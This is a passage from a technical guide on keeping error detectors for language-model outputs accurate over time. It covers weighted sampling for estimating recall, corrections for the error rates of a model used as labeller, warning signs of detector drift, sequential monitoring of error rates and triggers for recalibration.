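Sampling more heavily where errors are likely can reduce the labelling work. Suppose the team labels 500 of the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged steps and 500 of the other 18,700. It finds 80 errors in the first group and one in the second. Each labelled step stands for 2 steps in the first group and 37.4 in the second, so the estimate is 80 × 2 + 1 × 37.4, or about 197 missed errors. Without these weights, the estimate would be about 1,600. If the detector ranks most missed errors just below the threshold, as in this example, the margin of error is about a third smaller than with a simple random sample of the same size. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) estimates recall this way for a tool that detects changes to security rules.

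Using a language model as the labeller creates a problem when errors are rare. If 1% of unflagged steps are wrong, and the labeller catches 90% of errors but wrongly marks 1% of correct steps, it will report an error rate of 1.9%. The usual correction is

real error rate = (reported rate − labeller's false-positive rate) / (labeller's recall − labeller's false-positive rate)

which gives (1.9% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the labeller's own error rates must come from human-checked items sampled and weighted in the same way. Rates measured on a convenient set of easy examples would give the wrong correction.

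The first audit labels can also show which records to label next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited a language model's labels on LinkedIn records and estimated 22 misses for every false positive, so the researchers next labeled more unflagged records. After they added a location rule, the ratio fell to 2.7, and both flagged and unflagged records needed more labels.

### Signs of trouble

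| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The flag rate drifts | Errors have become more or less common, or the scores have shifted | Precision, which usually rises with the flag rate if errors are more common and falls if correct steps now score higher |
| Corrections run out in the first few steps | The threshold is too low for the length of the text, early scores are too high, or corrections trigger new flags | Where corrections occur, and how regenerated text scores |
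| The detector falls silent | The model or input format changed, the scoring code broke, or errors became rarer | Scores on stored answers with known errors |
| Precision holds but the net gain falls | The intervention repairs less or damages more, or the model now fixes these errors itself | Final answers when the system leaves a few flagged steps uncorrected at random |

New input formats can cause a sudden rise in flags. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on 192 replies from each of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, it raised 15 on one model and 69 on the other. Zero false alarms in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so chance can't explain the rise.

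Dividing the cap on corrections by the flag rate per step gives a rough estimate of how many steps the corrections will last. With a cap of three and a flag rate of 1.5%, they should last about 200 steps on average. If they usually run out by step 30, the real flag rate at the start is closer to 10%.

Whether a run without flags is suspicious depends on how often the detector should fire. If 22% of answers are normally flagged, 20 unflagged answers in a row will occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Sethi calculates that a gate that fires on 1% of decisions has a 55% chance of not firing in 60 decisions.

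If a detector reads the model's internal activity, updating the model is a common reason for the detector to stop flagging outputs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a study in which removing some of a model's weights lowered the flag rate of an unchanged probe at a fixed threshold. It also proposes a check that needs no new labels. The team runs its existing clean calibration prompts through the updated model, then uses the mean and spread of the new scores to estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed.

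A falling net gain is harder to spot because every figure about the detector can look normal. In the model report, if the repair rate fell from 30% to 15% and the damage rate rose from 10% to 20%, the same 220 corrections would fix about 26 answers and break 10. The net gain would drop from 46 answers to 16 with no change in the flag rate or precision. Raising the threshold would help only if the remaining flags were accurate enough to meet the new break-even point, so it makes sense to investigate the intervention first.

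### Monitor an error limit over time

Checking the error rate every day and reacting whenever it looks high will eventually produce a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this with the kind of betting rule described earlier for failing runs. Here each bet concerns a newly labelled item, and the evidence changes by

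new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (loss − limit))

where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the stake.

Suppose about 1% of unflagged steps are wrong, and the team wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 2%. A stake λ of about 1.02 suits detecting a rise to 4%. With this stake, each error doubles the evidence and each correct step multiplies it by about 0.98. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. If the expected error rate at each step, given the earlier results, never exceeds 2%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

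If the rate is 4% from the start, the alarm takes about 380 labels on average, and at 8% it takes about 80. If 200 labels at the usual 1% came first, they would shrink the evidence to about 0.07 and add roughly 340 labels to the delay at 4%. Timans and colleagues base their stakes on recent data to react faster. In their experiments on image classification, a plain running average followed the true risk closely but raised too many false alarms.

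They also run one such process for each candidate threshold to see which thresholds still appear to meet the limit. If none do, changing the threshold won't help and the model itself needs attention. But the false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't hold if a team keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

The method needs a label at every monitoring step. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a small number of human labels with machine labels. At each step, a second model grades 15 answers, and one answer with a true label shows how far off its grades are. In a question-answering test, the average error rate since the start passed its limit at step 280. Monitoring with both kinds of label raised an alarm around step 500, compared with 530 using true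 labels alone. This shortens the delay by only about an eighth, but the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model grades badly.

Another option is to use changes in the inputs to decide when to request labels. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, notes that with one label every 100 rounds, a problem that starts just after a label can continue for 99 rounds before the next one. Cao's system therefore requests many more labels when the inputs shift, but raises an alarm based only on the labels.

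A shift in the data can be harmless. Cao took an income classifier trained on California data and tested it in other parts of the United States. Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

With a 1% label budget, the system detected harmful shifts in about 1,100 to 2,000 rounds. The best of three methods that ignored the inputs took about 3.5 times as long. However, the harmless shift in DC made the system request more than 99% of all labels. When errors rose without any change in the inputs, the system raised no alarm within 200,000 rounds in 153 of 500 runs. A version that also used past labels to decide when to request new ones raised an alarm in every run. An input trigger therefore needs a limit on how many labels it can request and a routine random sample alongside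 it.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) uses a simpler monitor that compares the share of positive labels in successive batches with the share in the training period. The monitor detected the shift behind one failure and raised no false alarm on a stable stream, but two streams are too few to measure its reliability.

### When to recalibrate

Some changes call for new measurements before anything looks wrong:

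- **A new, retrained or compressed model** means repeating the whole procedure.
- **A new prompt, task or input format** calls for new calibration data and another check of false alarms, repairs and damage.
- **A longer output limit** requires recalibrating on texts of the new length and checking that the corrections still last.
- **A different intervention** needs new estimates of the repair rate, damage rate and cost, even if the detector stays the same.
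- **A new budget** may require only a new cut-off on recent scores.

If only the proportion of errors has changed, the team can adjust the scores with the base-rate correction described earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work in which 50 new labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. Fifty may be enough when a third of the items are positive, but if 2% of steps are wrong, 50 steps labelled at random would include about one error.

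A detector can still rank items well when its threshold needs replacing. In *Legible Failures* (2026), an unchanged probe still outperformed the model's own confidence for all six models when the vocabulary, irrelevant text or amount of interfering information changed. A team whose detector still ranks well can probably keep it and use its labels to set a new threshold.
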